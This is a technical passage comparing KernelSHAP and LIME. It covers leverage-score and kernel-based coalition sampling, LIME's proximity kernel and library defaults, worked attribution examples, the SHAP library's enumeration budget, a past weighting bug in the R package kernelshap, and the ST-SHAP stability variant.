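We can get the score from the coefficients in the previous section. If v(S) rises by 1, the attribution of each feature in S rises by 1/[s × C(M, s)]. The surrogate's output for S is φ₀ plus the attributions of its s features, and φ₀ does not change. So g(S) rises by s times that amount:

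leverage score of S = s × 1/[s × C(M, s)] = 1/C(M, s)

In the four-feature example, suppose the output for A alone rises from 3 to 4. A's attribution rises by 1/4, and those of B, C and D each fall by 1/12 to keep the sum at 15. The surrogate's output for A alone also rises by 1/4, which is that coalition's leverage score. If the output for A and B together rises by 1 instead, the attributions of A and B each rise by 1/12, so the surrogate's output for the pair rises by 1/6.

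Each of the C(M, s) coalitions of size s has a leverage score of 1/C(M, s), so the scores for each size add up to 1. Over all sizes they add up to M − 1, the number of attributions that remain free once the constraint fixes the attributions' total.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, derive the same result from the regression matrix. Their derivation shows why leverage differs from weight. The attributions have a fixed sum, so they cannot all rise together, and only the contrast between the present and missing features affects the fit. To measure this contrast, we subtract the average s/M from each of the M zeros and ones that describe the coalition, then sum the squares, which gives s(M − s)/M. For ten features, this is 0.9 for a coalition of one feature and 2.5 for a coalition of five.

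Musco and Witter prove that the full regression treats all such contrasts alike, in the sense that its matrix stretches each of them by the same factor. The leverage score is therefore proportional to the weight times the contrast. With the kernel in the form used here, we get

leverage score of S = k(s) × [s(M − s)/M] × M/(M − 1) = 1/C(M, s)

With ten features, a coalition of size 1 has 70 times the weight of a coalition of size 5 but only 25 times the leverage, because its contrast is 2.8 times smaller. The larger weight partly compensates for how little the smaller coalition reveals about the differences between features.

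### Why the weight does not settle how often to sample

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples them. The original method draws each coalition with probability proportional to its kernel weight. Musco and Witter call this choice heuristic, because the proof that the kernel-weighted regression has the Shapley values as its solution does not require it. The sampling frequencies determine how accurately KernelSHAP can approximate that regression from a limited number of coalitions.

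How often we draw a coalition and how much weight each draw gets are separate choices, because the weights can correct for the sampling frequencies. If we draw each coalition with probability p(S) and give each draw the weight k(s)/p(S), every coalition counts, on average, as much as it does in the full regression. When p(S) is proportional to the kernel, all draws get the same weight. If we instead draw every size equally often, with ten features, a draw of size 1 has to count 2.8 times as much as a draw of size 5. In both cases, the estimates approach the Shapley values as the sample grows.

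One alternative is to sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, which makes every coalition size equally likely. Another comes from *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026), which studies a version of KernelSHAP that Covert and Lee proposed. This version computes exactly the part of the solution that does not depend on the model, and uses the sample only to estimate the rest. In that estimate, each sampled output v(S) is multiplied by its Shapley coefficients and divided by the probability of sampling S. An output can distort the estimate most when its coefficients are large in magnitude and its probability is small, so the probability should increase with the magnitude of the coefficients.

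More precisely, v(S) has one Shapley coefficient for each of the M attributions, and the squares of these coefficients add up to M/[s(M − s) × C(M, s)²]. Li and colleagues show that the best probability for a coalition is proportional to the square root of this sum. Multiplying by the number of coalitions gives the probability of a size, which is proportional to 1/√[s(M − s)]. For ten features, the three rules lead to these frequencies:

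| Coalition size | In proportion to the kernel | In proportion to leverage | Li and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 19.6% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 or 8 | 11.0% | 11.1% | 11.3% |
| 3 or 7 | 8.4% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| 4 or 6 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 11.1% | 9.0% |

Li and colleagues prove that their rule minimises the number of evaluations in their error bound, which covers every value function whose outputs stay within a given range. The rule is the best choice for that bound and estimator, but not necessarily for a particular model. For a purely additive model, the surrogate matches every output, so the original regression returns the exact Shapley values from any sample that determines all the coefficients. For the voting model, only coalitions of size 5 distinguish the useless feature from the others, and kernel sampling draws that size least often.

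Sampling by the kernel also wastes draws on repeats. With ten features, about 39 of every 100 draws have size 1 or 9, but only 20 such coalitions exist. On average, those 39 draws include about 17 distinct coalitions, so about 22 draws are repeats. It makes more sense to evaluate all 20 once, give them their exact weights and use the remaining evaluations for other sizes.

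## How LIME weights its samples and what that changes

LIME fits the same kind of linear surrogate as KernelSHAP, but it gives the most weight to samples that resemble the instance being explained. A coalition with only one feature present gets one of the largest weights under the Shapley kernel but almost no weight in LIME. The two methods can therefore produce very different attributions from the same model outputs.

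### The objective and its penalty

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation of the model f as the function g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g fits f near the instance x, and the second measures how complex g is. For a linear surrogate, the first term is a weighted sum of squares:

L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

The sum covers the perturbed samples z, and D is the distance between z and x. The proximity kernel π is 1 at distance 0 and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate controlled by the kernel width σ. A sample at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

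The penalty Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying every set of that size, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso. In a shorter demonstration paper, they also allow other selection methods.

The paper's Python library does this somewhat differently. According to the LIME documentation, K is 10 by default for text and tables and 100,000 for images, which is effectively no limit. If K is six or less, the library adds features to the surrogate one at a time. If K is larger, it fits all the features together and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly towards zero.

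### Distances, widths and sampling

The distance, the width and the way of making samples all depend on the type of data. The library's defaults are as follows.

| Data | Distance | Width σ | How the library makes a sample | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Cosine | 25, on distances multiplied by 100 | Picks a number of words, then removes that many at random | 5,000 |
| Images | Cosine | 0.25 | Keeps or hides each patch with equal probability | 1,000 |
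| Tables | Euclidean | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | Draws a new value for every column | 5,000 |

Unlike the library, the paper suggests Euclidean distance for images and uses the same sampling rule for text and images. The rule picks how many components to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many components at random.

The width of 25 for text is equivalent to 0.25, because the library's text code first multiplies the cosine distances by 100. Cosine distances between strings of zeros and ones lie between 0 and 1, so without this scaling a width of 25 would give every sample nearly the same weight. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, a wrapper around LIME's image explainer, also has a default width of 25. The image explainer doesn't scale its cosine distances, so at that width all the weights would lie between 0.998 and 1, and the kernel would have almost no effect.

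The library also takes the square root of the published kernel, which is equivalent to multiplying σ by about 1.4. The calculations below use the published formula except where noted.

The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The explained instance is a string of M ones, and a coalition of size s is a string with s ones, so the distance between them is

D = 1 − √(s/M)

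For text and images, LIME's kernel therefore depends only on how many features are present, as the Shapley kernel does. With ten features and a kernel width of σ = 0.25, LIME gives a coalition of nine features a weight of 0.96 and a coalition of one a weight of 0.0006, about 1,700 times less. The Shapley kernel gives both a weight of 0.1.

For tables, the library instead divides each numerical column into quartiles by default and draws new values according to how often they occur in the training data. A feature counts as present if the drawn value falls in the same quartile as the instance's value, so a present feature is only close to its original value, and about a quarter of the draws fall in that quartile by chance. If the user turns the quartiles off, the library draws from a normal distribution centred on the training mean, unless the user chooses to centre it on the instance. The surrogate's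 coefficients are then slopes rather than effects of removing a feature.

### Sampling frequency counts as much as the kernel

A coalition sampled twice counts twice in the fit, so its effective weight is its kernel weight multiplied by how often it is sampled. Two versions of LIME with the same kernel but different sampling rules can therefore give different explanations, however many samples they use.

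Suppose an image has 100 patches and the library hides each with probability one half. Nearly all samples then have between 35 and 65 visible patches. The chance that a sample keeps 90 or more is at most about 1 in 10¹⁶, so in practice the only sample close to the original image is the image itself. The kernel gives more weight to samples with more visible patches, but this raises the average number of visible patches only from 50 to about 52. A patch's coefficient therefore measures roughly what the patch adds when about half of the others are hidden, rather than what it adds when the image is nearly intact.

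The default kernel is weaker still for tabular data. The squared Euclidean distance is the number of features that don't match the instance, so each additional match multiplies a sample's weight by exp(1/σ²). With ten features, this factor is 1.19, which raises the weighted share of samples that match on a given feature from 25% to 28%. The regression therefore mostly compares rows that share two or three quartiles with the instance.

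With text, the LIME library removes at least one word from every one of its 5,000 rows except the first, which is the original text. KernelSHAP gives that same coalition, with every word present, infinite weight. According to the documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, changing how the samples are generated may be more efficient than relying on the weights when the kernel is wide.

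### The four-feature example

In the running example, A adds 3 on its own, and B, C and D add 12 if all three are present. Suppose LIME uses cosine distance, σ = 0.25 and no penalty, and evaluates each of the 16 coalitions equally often, as the image rule does on average. The two kernels compare as follows.

| Coalition size | Cosine distance | LIME weight | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
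| 3 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.253 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0000001 | infinite |

(The angle to a string of zeros is undefined, so the last row uses the common convention of setting the distance to 1.)

The weighted regression gives A about 3.01 and B, C and D about 7.07 each. These add up to 24.2, which is 9.2 more than the model's output of 15. The intercept φ₀ is −11.53, although the model outputs 0 with no features. Adding it to the coefficients gives a surrogate prediction of 12.69 for the full set, which is below the model's 15.

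B gets 7.07 instead of its Shapley value of 4 because LIME looks mainly at large coalitions. In those, C and D are usually present, so adding B often completes the bonus. Changing the width moves the result a long way:

| Weights | A | B, C and D, each | φ₀ | Surrogate's output for the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 3 | 12 | −24 | 15 |
| LIME, σ = 0.25 | 3.01 | 7.07 | −11.53 | 12.69 |
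| Equal weights | 3 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| Shapley kernel | 3 | 4 | 0 | 15 |

As σ approaches zero, the full set and the four trios dominate the fit. The surrogate has five unknowns, so it can match all five of their outputs, and each coefficient then equals the feature's leave-one-out effect. With σ = 0.1, the coefficients are close to those effects, at 2.99 for A and 11.97 for each of the others. As σ grows, the weights approach equality and the coefficients approach the Banzhaf values from the earlier section, which are 3 for every feature.

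Users therefore have to choose the kernel width themselves, since LIME's objective does not set it, and their choice can determine the explanation. The ELI5 documentation warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

The sampling rule has a similar effect. If we keep σ = 0.25 but draw sizes 1 to 4 equally often, as in the paper's rule, A gets 3.39, the others get 8.53, and the surrogate predicts 14.26 for the full set. With the library's text rule, applied to a four-word text, A would get −0.46 under the published kernel and 0.42 under the library's kernel, which is the square root of the published one. Both values are below the 3 that A adds to every coalition because the full set is nearly missing from the sample. Of the other coalitions, only the one missing just A gets the bonus, so the regression associates A with losing it.

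Limiting the number of features also changes the coefficients. If LIME can keep only three, it drops A, which has the smallest coefficient, even though A's contribution is the only one that never depends on other features. Refitting with B, C and D, again using the image rule and σ = 0.25, gives each a coefficient of 6.53.

### One formula for several of these results

Suppose that, after weighting, each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. A feature's coefficient is then its average contribution when each of the others is present with that probability. For B, this is 12p², because B adds 12 only if C and D are both present.

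B gets its leave-one-out effect of 12 when p is close to 1 and its Banzhaf value of 3 when p = 1/2. The same pattern holds for the default for tables: with four columns, the quartile matches and the kernel together give p = 0.34, so B would get 12 × 0.34², or about 1.4.

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all values of p from 0 to 1, rather than using a single p. If every feature has a random arrival time between 0 and 1, the features arrive in a random order, as in the definition of the Shapley value. When B arrives at time p, each other feature has probability p of having arrived already, so averaging over B's arrival times means averaging over p. The average of B's contribution, 12p², is 4. LIME's width and sampling rule concentrate the comparison on part of this range, while the Shapley kernel covers all of it evenly.

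### Bonuses that need two features

The Shapley kernel gives a coalition and its complement the same weight, as does weighting all coalitions equally. When a bonus requires two features, any kernel with this symmetry gives each of them exactly half.

To see why, we can split the product that represents the bonus into two parts:

zᵢzⱼ = [(zᵢ + zⱼ)/2 − 1/4] + (zᵢ − 1/2)(zⱼ − 1/2)

The part in square brackets is linear, so the surrogate reproduces it exactly and gives each feature a coefficient of 1/2. The other part is 1/4 if both features are present or both are absent, and −1/4 otherwise. It has the same value for a coalition and its complement, but every feature present in one is absent from the other. If fitting one would raise a feature's coefficient, fitting the other would lower it by the same amount, and with equal weights the two effects cancel. The second part can therefore change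 only the constant φ₀. The coefficients stay the same even if constraints fix φ₀.

LIME's kernel gives the full set a weight of 1 and the empty coalition almost none, so small coalitions don't offset large ones in the fit. Suppose a model with four features adds 12 to its output only when B and C are both present. A symmetric kernel gives each of them 6, while LIME with σ = 0.25 and equal sampling gives each 9.44, for a total of almost 19.

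When a bonus depends on three or more features, symmetric weights alone do not determine how much credit each feature gets. In the running example, the Shapley kernel and equal weights are both symmetric, but the Shapley kernel gives B a credit of 4 and equal weights give it 3.

### Are the methods identical except for the kernel?

In the published reviews, the referee who found Lundberg and Lee's first proof incomplete understood LIME and KernelSHAP to be "identical except for the choice of weighting kernel". Lundberg and Lee had left LIME out of a comparison on images of handwritten digits because its standard version divides images into large patches. The referee asked why they had not simply put LIME's kernel into their own code.

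The referee was right about the bare regression. If LIME and KernelSHAP use the same coalitions, fill in removed features the same way and apply no penalty, they differ only in their weights. KernelSHAP's two constraints aren't a further difference, because they follow from the kernel's infinite weights.

The methods that people actually run differ in more ways:

| | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
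| Kernel | Largest for the full set, falls as features are removed | Largest for very small and very large coalitions |
| Sampling | Follows a rule unrelated to the kernel | Originally in proportion to the kernel |
| Constraints | None | Matches the base value and the prediction exactly |
| Penalty | At most K features, and ridge shrinkage in the library | None in the theorem |
| Filling of removed features | Deletes words, greys out image patches, draws table values from the training distribution | Usually averages over background data |
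| What is guaranteed | The best weighted fit to the samples for the chosen features and settings | The exact Shapley values of v if the regression includes all coalitions |

Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's replacement of removed features corresponds to a simplified version of their own, in which each removed feature takes a single typical value. One can use either typical values or background data with either the Shapley kernel or LIME's.

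Putting the Shapley kernel into LIME is not enough to get Shapley values, because the weights must also correct for how LIME samples coalitions. In the running example, consider a version of LIME that uses the Shapley kernel, keeps the two constraints, and draws all coalition sizes equally often. Each pair is drawn less often than each single feature or trio, because there are six pairs but only four single features and four trios. The fit gives A 2.625 and each of the others 4.125, while the Shapley values are 3 and 4. Taking more samples does not remove this error.

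Lundberg and Lee included LIME in the digit comparison in their published paper. They treated each pixel of the digit as a separate feature and gave both methods 50,000 samples. They then removed 20% of the pixels, chosen using each method's attributions, to turn an 8 into a 3. They judged that the results on 20 random images favoured attributions closer to Shapley values.

### The experiments of 2016 and 2017

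In the earliest direct comparison, Lundberg and Lee explained one prediction from each of two decision trees with KernelSHAP, LIME and the older method of sampling feature orders. One tree used all 10 of its input features, and the other used only 3 of 100. For each number of model runs, they repeated the estimate 200 times and plotted the 10th to 90th percentile range.

LIME's attributions differed noticeably in size from the Shapley values for the tree with 3 relevant features. For the other tree, some of LIME's attributions had the opposite sign from the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee concluded that no ordinary local kernel could replace theirs.

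This shows that LIME does not estimate Shapley values, which it was never designed to do. It is weaker evidence about the kernel's effect, because Lundberg and Lee ran LIME's open-source code, and its sampling and feature selection may also have contributed to the difference. Their own method also used a lasso, with a correction for the bias it causes, although their theorem requires a regression without a penalty.

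In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee also ran a test with 30 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They described a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. The participants had to divide the score of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough.

Each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of the 5 points it adds to the score if it comes first and the 3 it subtracts if it comes second. LIME with cosine distance and σ = 0.25 would give each symptom −3. It puts almost no weight on the healthy patient, so the fit depends almost entirely on the rise in score from 2 to 5 when one symptom is removed. This is the same kind of reversal as in the decision tree.

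In a second story, three men earned money based on the highest score any of them achieved. They scored 5, 4 and 0, so together they earned $5. Another 52 participants decided how to divide the money among the men. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while the leave-one-out effects are $1, $0 and $0, which leaves $4 unassigned. In both stories, Lundberg and Lee found that people's most common answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods.

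The referee objected that these cases favoured SHAP and that its superiority was contentious. The objection seems fair, because in both tasks people had to divide a total, and the Shapley value is a rule for dividing totals. If Lundberg and Lee had asked how a cough changes the score of a patient who already has a fever, −3 would have been the right answer.

The referee also offered a counterexample. Some units in a neural network output zero unless the input matches a pattern well enough. If the input is pure noise, a person might say that no pixel mattered, because nothing matched. Shapley values could still give positive credit to the pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest. The published paper does not test this case with people. Two short stories with 82 participants in total are not enough to decide which method people find more natural.

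### What "local" means

LIME's kernel is supposed to make the surrogate accurate near the instance, but it measures nearness by how many features a sample keeps, not by how far the replaced values are from the original ones. If a 40-year-old applicant's age is removed, the sample may have an age of 41 or 85, and with on/off features both samples can have the same weight.

In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) argue that for this reason both LIME and SHAP capture global behaviour. Their example has two features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The model outputs twice the square of the second feature if the first is positive, and the negative of its square otherwise. With the second feature fixed at 2, the output is 8 or −4 and changes only where the first feature crosses zero.

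The first feature's Shapley value is 3.75 whenever the feature is positive and −3.75 whenever it is negative. It is the same at 0.01, where a small change can flip the output, as at 3. Distance to the boundary has no effect because the removed features take values from the whole population. LIME's attributions were also constant on each side of the boundary.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which keeps the Shapley kernel but changes the value function so that its average over background rows gives more weight to those close to the instance. In the example, the first feature's attribution then shrinks as the instance moves away from the boundary. The attributions still satisfy the Shapley properties, but they add up to the prediction minus the average output in the neighbourhood, which makes them hard to compare with ordinary SHAP values.

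This method also requires choosing a width. A very large width makes it ordinary KernelSHAP, and a very small one sends all attributions to zero because the replacements are almost identical to the original values. Fitting a tangent to the model near the instance is a simpler way to make an explanation local, but Ghalebikesabi and colleagues consider it less stable and sometimes misleading. In the same example, a linear fit close to the boundary gave the second feature positive credit at some points where that feature lowered the output.

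Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found some evidence that nearby replacements help in practice. An attacker can build a model that discriminates on real rows but behaves fairly on the unrealistic mixtures that explanation methods create. When the researchers tested such a model, which relied on race, on data about reoffending, the attack distorted Neighbourhood SHAP less than KernelSHAP, on average over ten runs. Classifiers also had more trouble telling real rows from mixed ones when the replacements came from nearby.

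The regression kernel cannot make either method local in the everyday sense of keeping samples close to the original input, because the value function determines how far the inputs move. The kernel only determines which combinations of features count in the regression. LIME's narrow kernel is local only in that it gives most of the weight to samples with few features removed.

Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed another view, in which both methods approximate the model by fitting a simple function to it, each over its own neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey take this to mean that choosing a method amounts to choosing which properties to keep.

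In the running example, with LIME's weights at σ = 0.25, the total squared gap between surrogate and model is 48.6 for LIME's surrogate and 205.8 for the surrogate that uses the Shapley values. LIME's surrogate is therefore much better at predicting what happens when a few features are removed. But it misses the explained prediction by 2.31 and the output of the empty coalition by 11.53, while the Shapley surrogate matches both exactly.

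Later comparisons suggest that the choice of method matters on real data too. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that covered six attribution methods and four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking. The study compared whole methods, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the weights and how much from how each method removes features.

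KernelSHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the base value among the features, whereas LIME finds the short linear formula that best predicts the output when some features are removed.

The LIME library's introduction uses the second reading of the coefficients. In its example, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a 0.58 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11. The introduction subtracts both coefficients from 0.58 to predict the probability without the two words. The result should be 0.33, but the introduction prints 0.31. Shapley values can't be used this way. In the running example, removing B lowers the output by 12, but B's Shapley value is 4.

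## Spending the budget on the smallest and largest coalitions first

Random sampling keeps drawing the same few small and large coalitions, so the SHAP library evaluates these systematically and samples only the others. It starts with sizes 1 and M − 1, then 2 and M − 2, and works towards the middle for as long as the budget is large enough. The budget is the number of coalitions to evaluate, not counting the empty coalition and the full set.

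### The default budget

According to the SHAP documentation, the default budget is 2M + 2,048 evaluations. There are M coalitions of size 1 and M of size M − 1, so the default covers both sizes and leaves 2,048 evaluations for the rest.

The documentation describes the budget as the number of times to re-evaluate the model. This can be misleading because each coalition takes one model run per background row. With 12 features and 100 background rows, the default of 2,072 coalitions takes 207,200 runs, or about three and a half minutes at a millisecond per run.

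Other libraries use very different default numbers of samples. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, uses 25, while MindSpore (2022), from Huawei, uses 5,000. With 30 features, 25 samples are too few to determine the attributions, since 29 attributions remain free after their sum is fixed.

### The rule for when to stop

The library's procedure is as follows, where the weight of a size is its total weight, (M − 1)/[s × (M − s)].

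```
budget = the user's choice, or 2M + 2048
left   = the smaller of budget and 2^M - 2

for s = 1, 2, 3, ... up to M/2:
    n     = number of coalitions of sizes s and M - s
    share = weight of sizes s and M - s
            / weight of all sizes not yet enumerated
    if left * share < n:
        stop the loop
    evaluate all n coalitions and give each its exact weight
    left = left - n

if any sizes remain:
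    sample coalitions from them until the budget is used up
    scale the sampled weights to add up to the weight of those sizes
```

(If M is even, the middle size M/2 has no partner and counts once.)

The product of `left` and `share` is the number of draws that sizes s and M − s would get if the library sampled the remaining budget by kernel weight. If this number is at least n, each of the n coalitions of these sizes would be drawn at least once on average. Listing them all then takes no more evaluations than sampling would, and it avoids repeated or missed coalitions. If the number is smaller than n, listing them all would use evaluations that the kernel assigns to sizes nearer the middle.

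Kelodjou and colleagues describe the rule as two conditions: the remaining budget must cover all coalitions of the two sizes, and their weight must be large enough to justify including them all. The first condition is redundant because a share is never more than 1, so any two sizes that meet the second condition also meet the first.

The rule also never stops early when the budget covers every coalition. Among the coalitions not yet enumerated, those of the smallest and largest sizes each have the most weight, so their share of the remaining weight is at least as large as their share of the remaining coalitions. Every pair of sizes therefore passes in turn.

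### Worked budgets

With 11 features, there are 2,046 coalitions and the default budget is 2,070, so the library evaluates every coalition. A regression on all 11 features then gives the exact Shapley values for the chosen value function v. Since version 0.47.0, the library by default selects only ten features for the regression, so the user has to raise this limit to get the exact result.

With 12 features, there are 4,094 coalitions and the default budget of 2,072 covers about half.

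| Sizes | Coalitions | Budget left | Share of the remaining weight | Draws they would get | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 24 | 2,072 | 36.1% | 748 | Enumerate |
| 2 and 10 | 132 | 2,048 | 31.1% | 637 | Enumerate |
| 3 and 9 | 440 | 1,916 | 33.4% | 641 | Enumerate |
| 4 and 8 | 990 | 1,476 | 42.4% | 626 | Stop |

The library enumerates 596 coalitions, which hold 71% of the weight, and has 1,476 evaluations left for the 3,498 coalitions of sizes 4 to 8. It could evaluate all 990 coalitions of sizes 4 and 8, but that would leave only 486 evaluations for sizes 5 to 7, which hold more than half of the remaining weight. The rule would enumerate sizes 4 and 8 if the total budget were at least 2,932 evaluations.

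With 30 features, the default budget is 2,108 evaluations. Sizes 1 and 29 have 60 coalitions between them and 550 expected draws, so the library enumerates them all. These 60 coalitions hold 26% of the total weight. Sizes 2 and 28 have 870 coalitions but only 375 expected draws, so the library stops enumerating and uses the remaining 2,048 evaluations on randomly sampled coalitions.

Repeating this calculation for other numbers of features gives the following cut-offs for the default budget.

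| Number of features | Sizes that the library enumerates |
|---|---|
| Up to 11 | All |
| 12 or 13 | 1 to 3 and M − 3 to M − 1 |
| 14 to 21 | 1, 2, M − 2 and M − 1 |
| 22 to 209 | 1 and M − 1 |
| 210 or more | None |

The last row applies to a 28 by 28 image explained pixel by pixel, which has 784 features and a default budget of 3,616. That budget is more than twice the 1,568 coalitions of sizes 1 and 783, but those sizes would get only about 500 draws, so the library enumerates neither size and draws all its coalitions at random. The library would need a budget of about 11,340 to enumerate them.

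### How the two parts share the weight

The enumerated coalitions keep the exact kernel weights they have in the full regression, while the sampled ones share the total weight of the remaining sizes. With 12 features, each coalition of size 1 has a weight of 0.083 and each of size 3 has a weight of 0.0019. Sizes 4 to 8 have a total weight of 1.62, which is divided among the 1,476 sampled coalitions. Each gets 0.0011 if none is drawn twice, and any coalition that is drawn twice gets double the weight of one drawn once.

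This is more than the sampled coalitions' own kernel weights, which range from 0.0007 for size 4 to 0.0003 for size 6. The increase is needed because each sampled coalition also represents others that the library did not evaluate. Without it, sizes 4 to 8 would count less than half as much as they should, and the fit would give too much weight to the smallest and largest coalitions.

The four-feature example, in which A adds 3 and B, C and D jointly add 12, shows how much can depend on the sampled part. Sizes 1 and 3 have eight coalitions and 8/11 of the weight, so the library enumerates them once the budget reaches 11. A budget of 10 is enough to evaluate all eight, but the library would sample instead because their share of the budget would be only 7.3 evaluations. With a budget of 11, three evaluations remain for the six coalitions of two features, which have a total weight of 0.75. If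 three different coalitions are sampled once each, each gets a weight of 0.25 instead of its usual 0.125.

If the three sampled coalitions are the ones that contain A, the regression gives A an attribution of 0 and each of the others 5. If they are the three without A, it gives A 6 and each of the others 3. The other samples put A between 0 and 6, while its Shapley value is 3. Three more evaluations would complete the set and remove the error. With so few features there is no reason to skip them, but the same thing happens on a larger scale with 12 or more features. The enumerated part is identical in every run, so all the differences between runs come from the sampled part.

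### The R package kernelshap

The R package *kernelshap*, by Mayer and Watson (2025), combines enumeration and sampling in a similar way but lets the user choose how many sizes to enumerate by setting the hybrid degree. At degree 1, the package enumerates sizes 1 and p − 1, where p is the number of features. Degree 2 adds sizes 2 and p − 2, for p(p + 1) coalitions in total, and higher degrees continue toward the middle sizes. Degree 0 uses only sampling, which the package's current documentation calls strictly worse and recommends only for studying the algorithm.

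By default, the package evaluates every coalition for up to eight features, uses degree 2 for nine to 16 features, and uses degree 1 for more than 16. It samples coalitions of the remaining sizes in rounds of 2p until the estimates are precise enough, instead of using a fixed budget.

The two libraries can therefore enumerate different numbers of coalitions for the same problem. With 10 features, SHAP evaluates all 1,022 coalitions by default, while *kernelshap* enumerates 110 and samples the rest. With 12 features, SHAP enumerates 596 coalitions, while *kernelshap* enumerates 156 that hold 56% of the weight. With 30 features, both enumerate the same 60.

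An older edition of the package's introduction tests the scheme on a linear model with ten features. This is a very easy test, because a linear surrogate fits a linear model perfectly and almost any sample gives the exact answer. The degree-2 hybrid finished after two rounds and 150 coalitions, and its attributions were identical to those from all 1,022. Pure sampling with 160 coalitions also gave the exact answer. According to the package's introduction on RDocumentation, the sampling versions match the exact ones whenever the model's features interact at most in pairs. For those models, the hybrid degree affects only the running time.

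### An error in the package's weights

An older edition of the documentation, *Kernel SHAP*, states that sizes 1 and p − 1 hold at least 75% of the kernel's weight, and that adding sizes 2 and p − 2 brings the share to at least 92%. Both figures are wrong for the Shapley kernel. With ten features, the correct shares are 39% and 61%.

The cause is a function in the package's code. In a 2024 version, the function is supposed to return the probability of each coalition size, but it uses k(s), the weight of a single coalition, without multiplying it by C(p, s), the number of coalitions of that size.

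The omission reproduces the documentation's figures. With k(s) alone, the share of sizes 1 and p − 1 is lowest at five and six features, at exactly 75%. The share of the four outermost sizes is lowest at seven features, at 92.3%. With ten features, those four sizes get 94.9%, and the older introduction gives 0.9487952 as the proportion its example covers exactly.

The error affected the code as well as the documentation. When the package enumerated coalitions, it divided the supposed total weight of each size by the number of coalitions of that size to get the weight of one coalition. Since the total was missing the factor C(p, s), each coalition got a weight of k(s)/C(p, s) instead of k(s), which is far too little for the middle sizes. This made even a regression on all coalitions slightly inaccurate. In the four-feature example, these weights give A 2.625 and each of the others 4.125, instead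 of 3 and 4.

ModelOriented (2025), the group that hosts the package, reports in the July 2025 news for version 0.9.0 that it fixed a bug in the kernel weights with input from Mario Wüthrich and Ian Covert. The entry doesn't describe the bug, but the effects it lists fit this one. Models whose features interact at most in pairs were unaffected, as expected, because the faulty weights were still the same for a coalition and its complement, and any weights with this symmetry split a two-feature bonus equally. Exact KernelSHAP also began to agree with the package's other exact method, which averages over feature orders without using the kernel. The percentages are gone from the documentation of version 0.9.1. They already appeared in the news for September 2022, so the error probably lasted almost three years.

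ModelOriented describes the resulting differences as typically very small. This is plausible for many models, but the ten-feature voting model, which outputs 1 if at least five of the first nine features are present, is an exception. With all 1,022 coalitions and the faulty weights, the tenth feature gets 0.087 instead of 0, while each voting feature gets 0.101 instead of 0.111. The explanation would make the tenth feature, which has no effect, look almost as important as the others.

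### Filling the sizes in order

Kelodjou and colleagues start from a different complaint, that KernelSHAP gives different answers when run twice on the same instance. They explained one instance from a dry bean data set several times with identical settings, asking each time for the four most important features. Three of the runs they show produced different sets of four.

They measured stability with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features that appear in every run divided by the number that appear in at least one. They report 0.74 for 20 runs on this instance with a budget of 200. This is presumably some kind of average, because it can't be a single coefficient as they define it. If every run selects four features and at least two runs differ, at most three features appear in every run and at least five appear in at least one, so the coefficient is at most 0.6.

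They blame the instability on the random part of the sample and propose a variant called ST-SHAP, for Stable SHAP. It fills the sizes in order for as long as the budget covers them, whatever their weight, and samples only from the first pair of sizes that it cannot complete. Their example has 15 features and a budget of 1,200:

| Sizes | Coalitions | Evaluated by KernelSHAP | Evaluated by ST-SHAP |
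|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 14 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 and 13 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 and 12 | 910 | Part of a random 960 | 910 |
| 4 and 11 | 2,730 | Part of the same 960 | 50 at random |
| 5 to 10 | 28,886 | Part of the same 960 | None |

If the user picks a budget that exactly completes a pair of sizes, such as 30 or 240 here, ST-SHAP involves no randomness.

Kelodjou and colleagues compared the two methods on eight data sets with 12 to 57 features, using support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. They drew ten test instances from each data set and explained each instance 20 times per budget. The budgets ranged from 10 to 2,000 coalitions and included those that exactly complete a pair of sizes, which are 26, 182 and 754 for the Boston house prices data, with its 13 features. At budgets that complete a pair, ST-SHAP's coefficient was always 1, and near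 them ST-SHAP was more stable than KernelSHAP. On the dry beans data, it was generally more stable at other budgets too.

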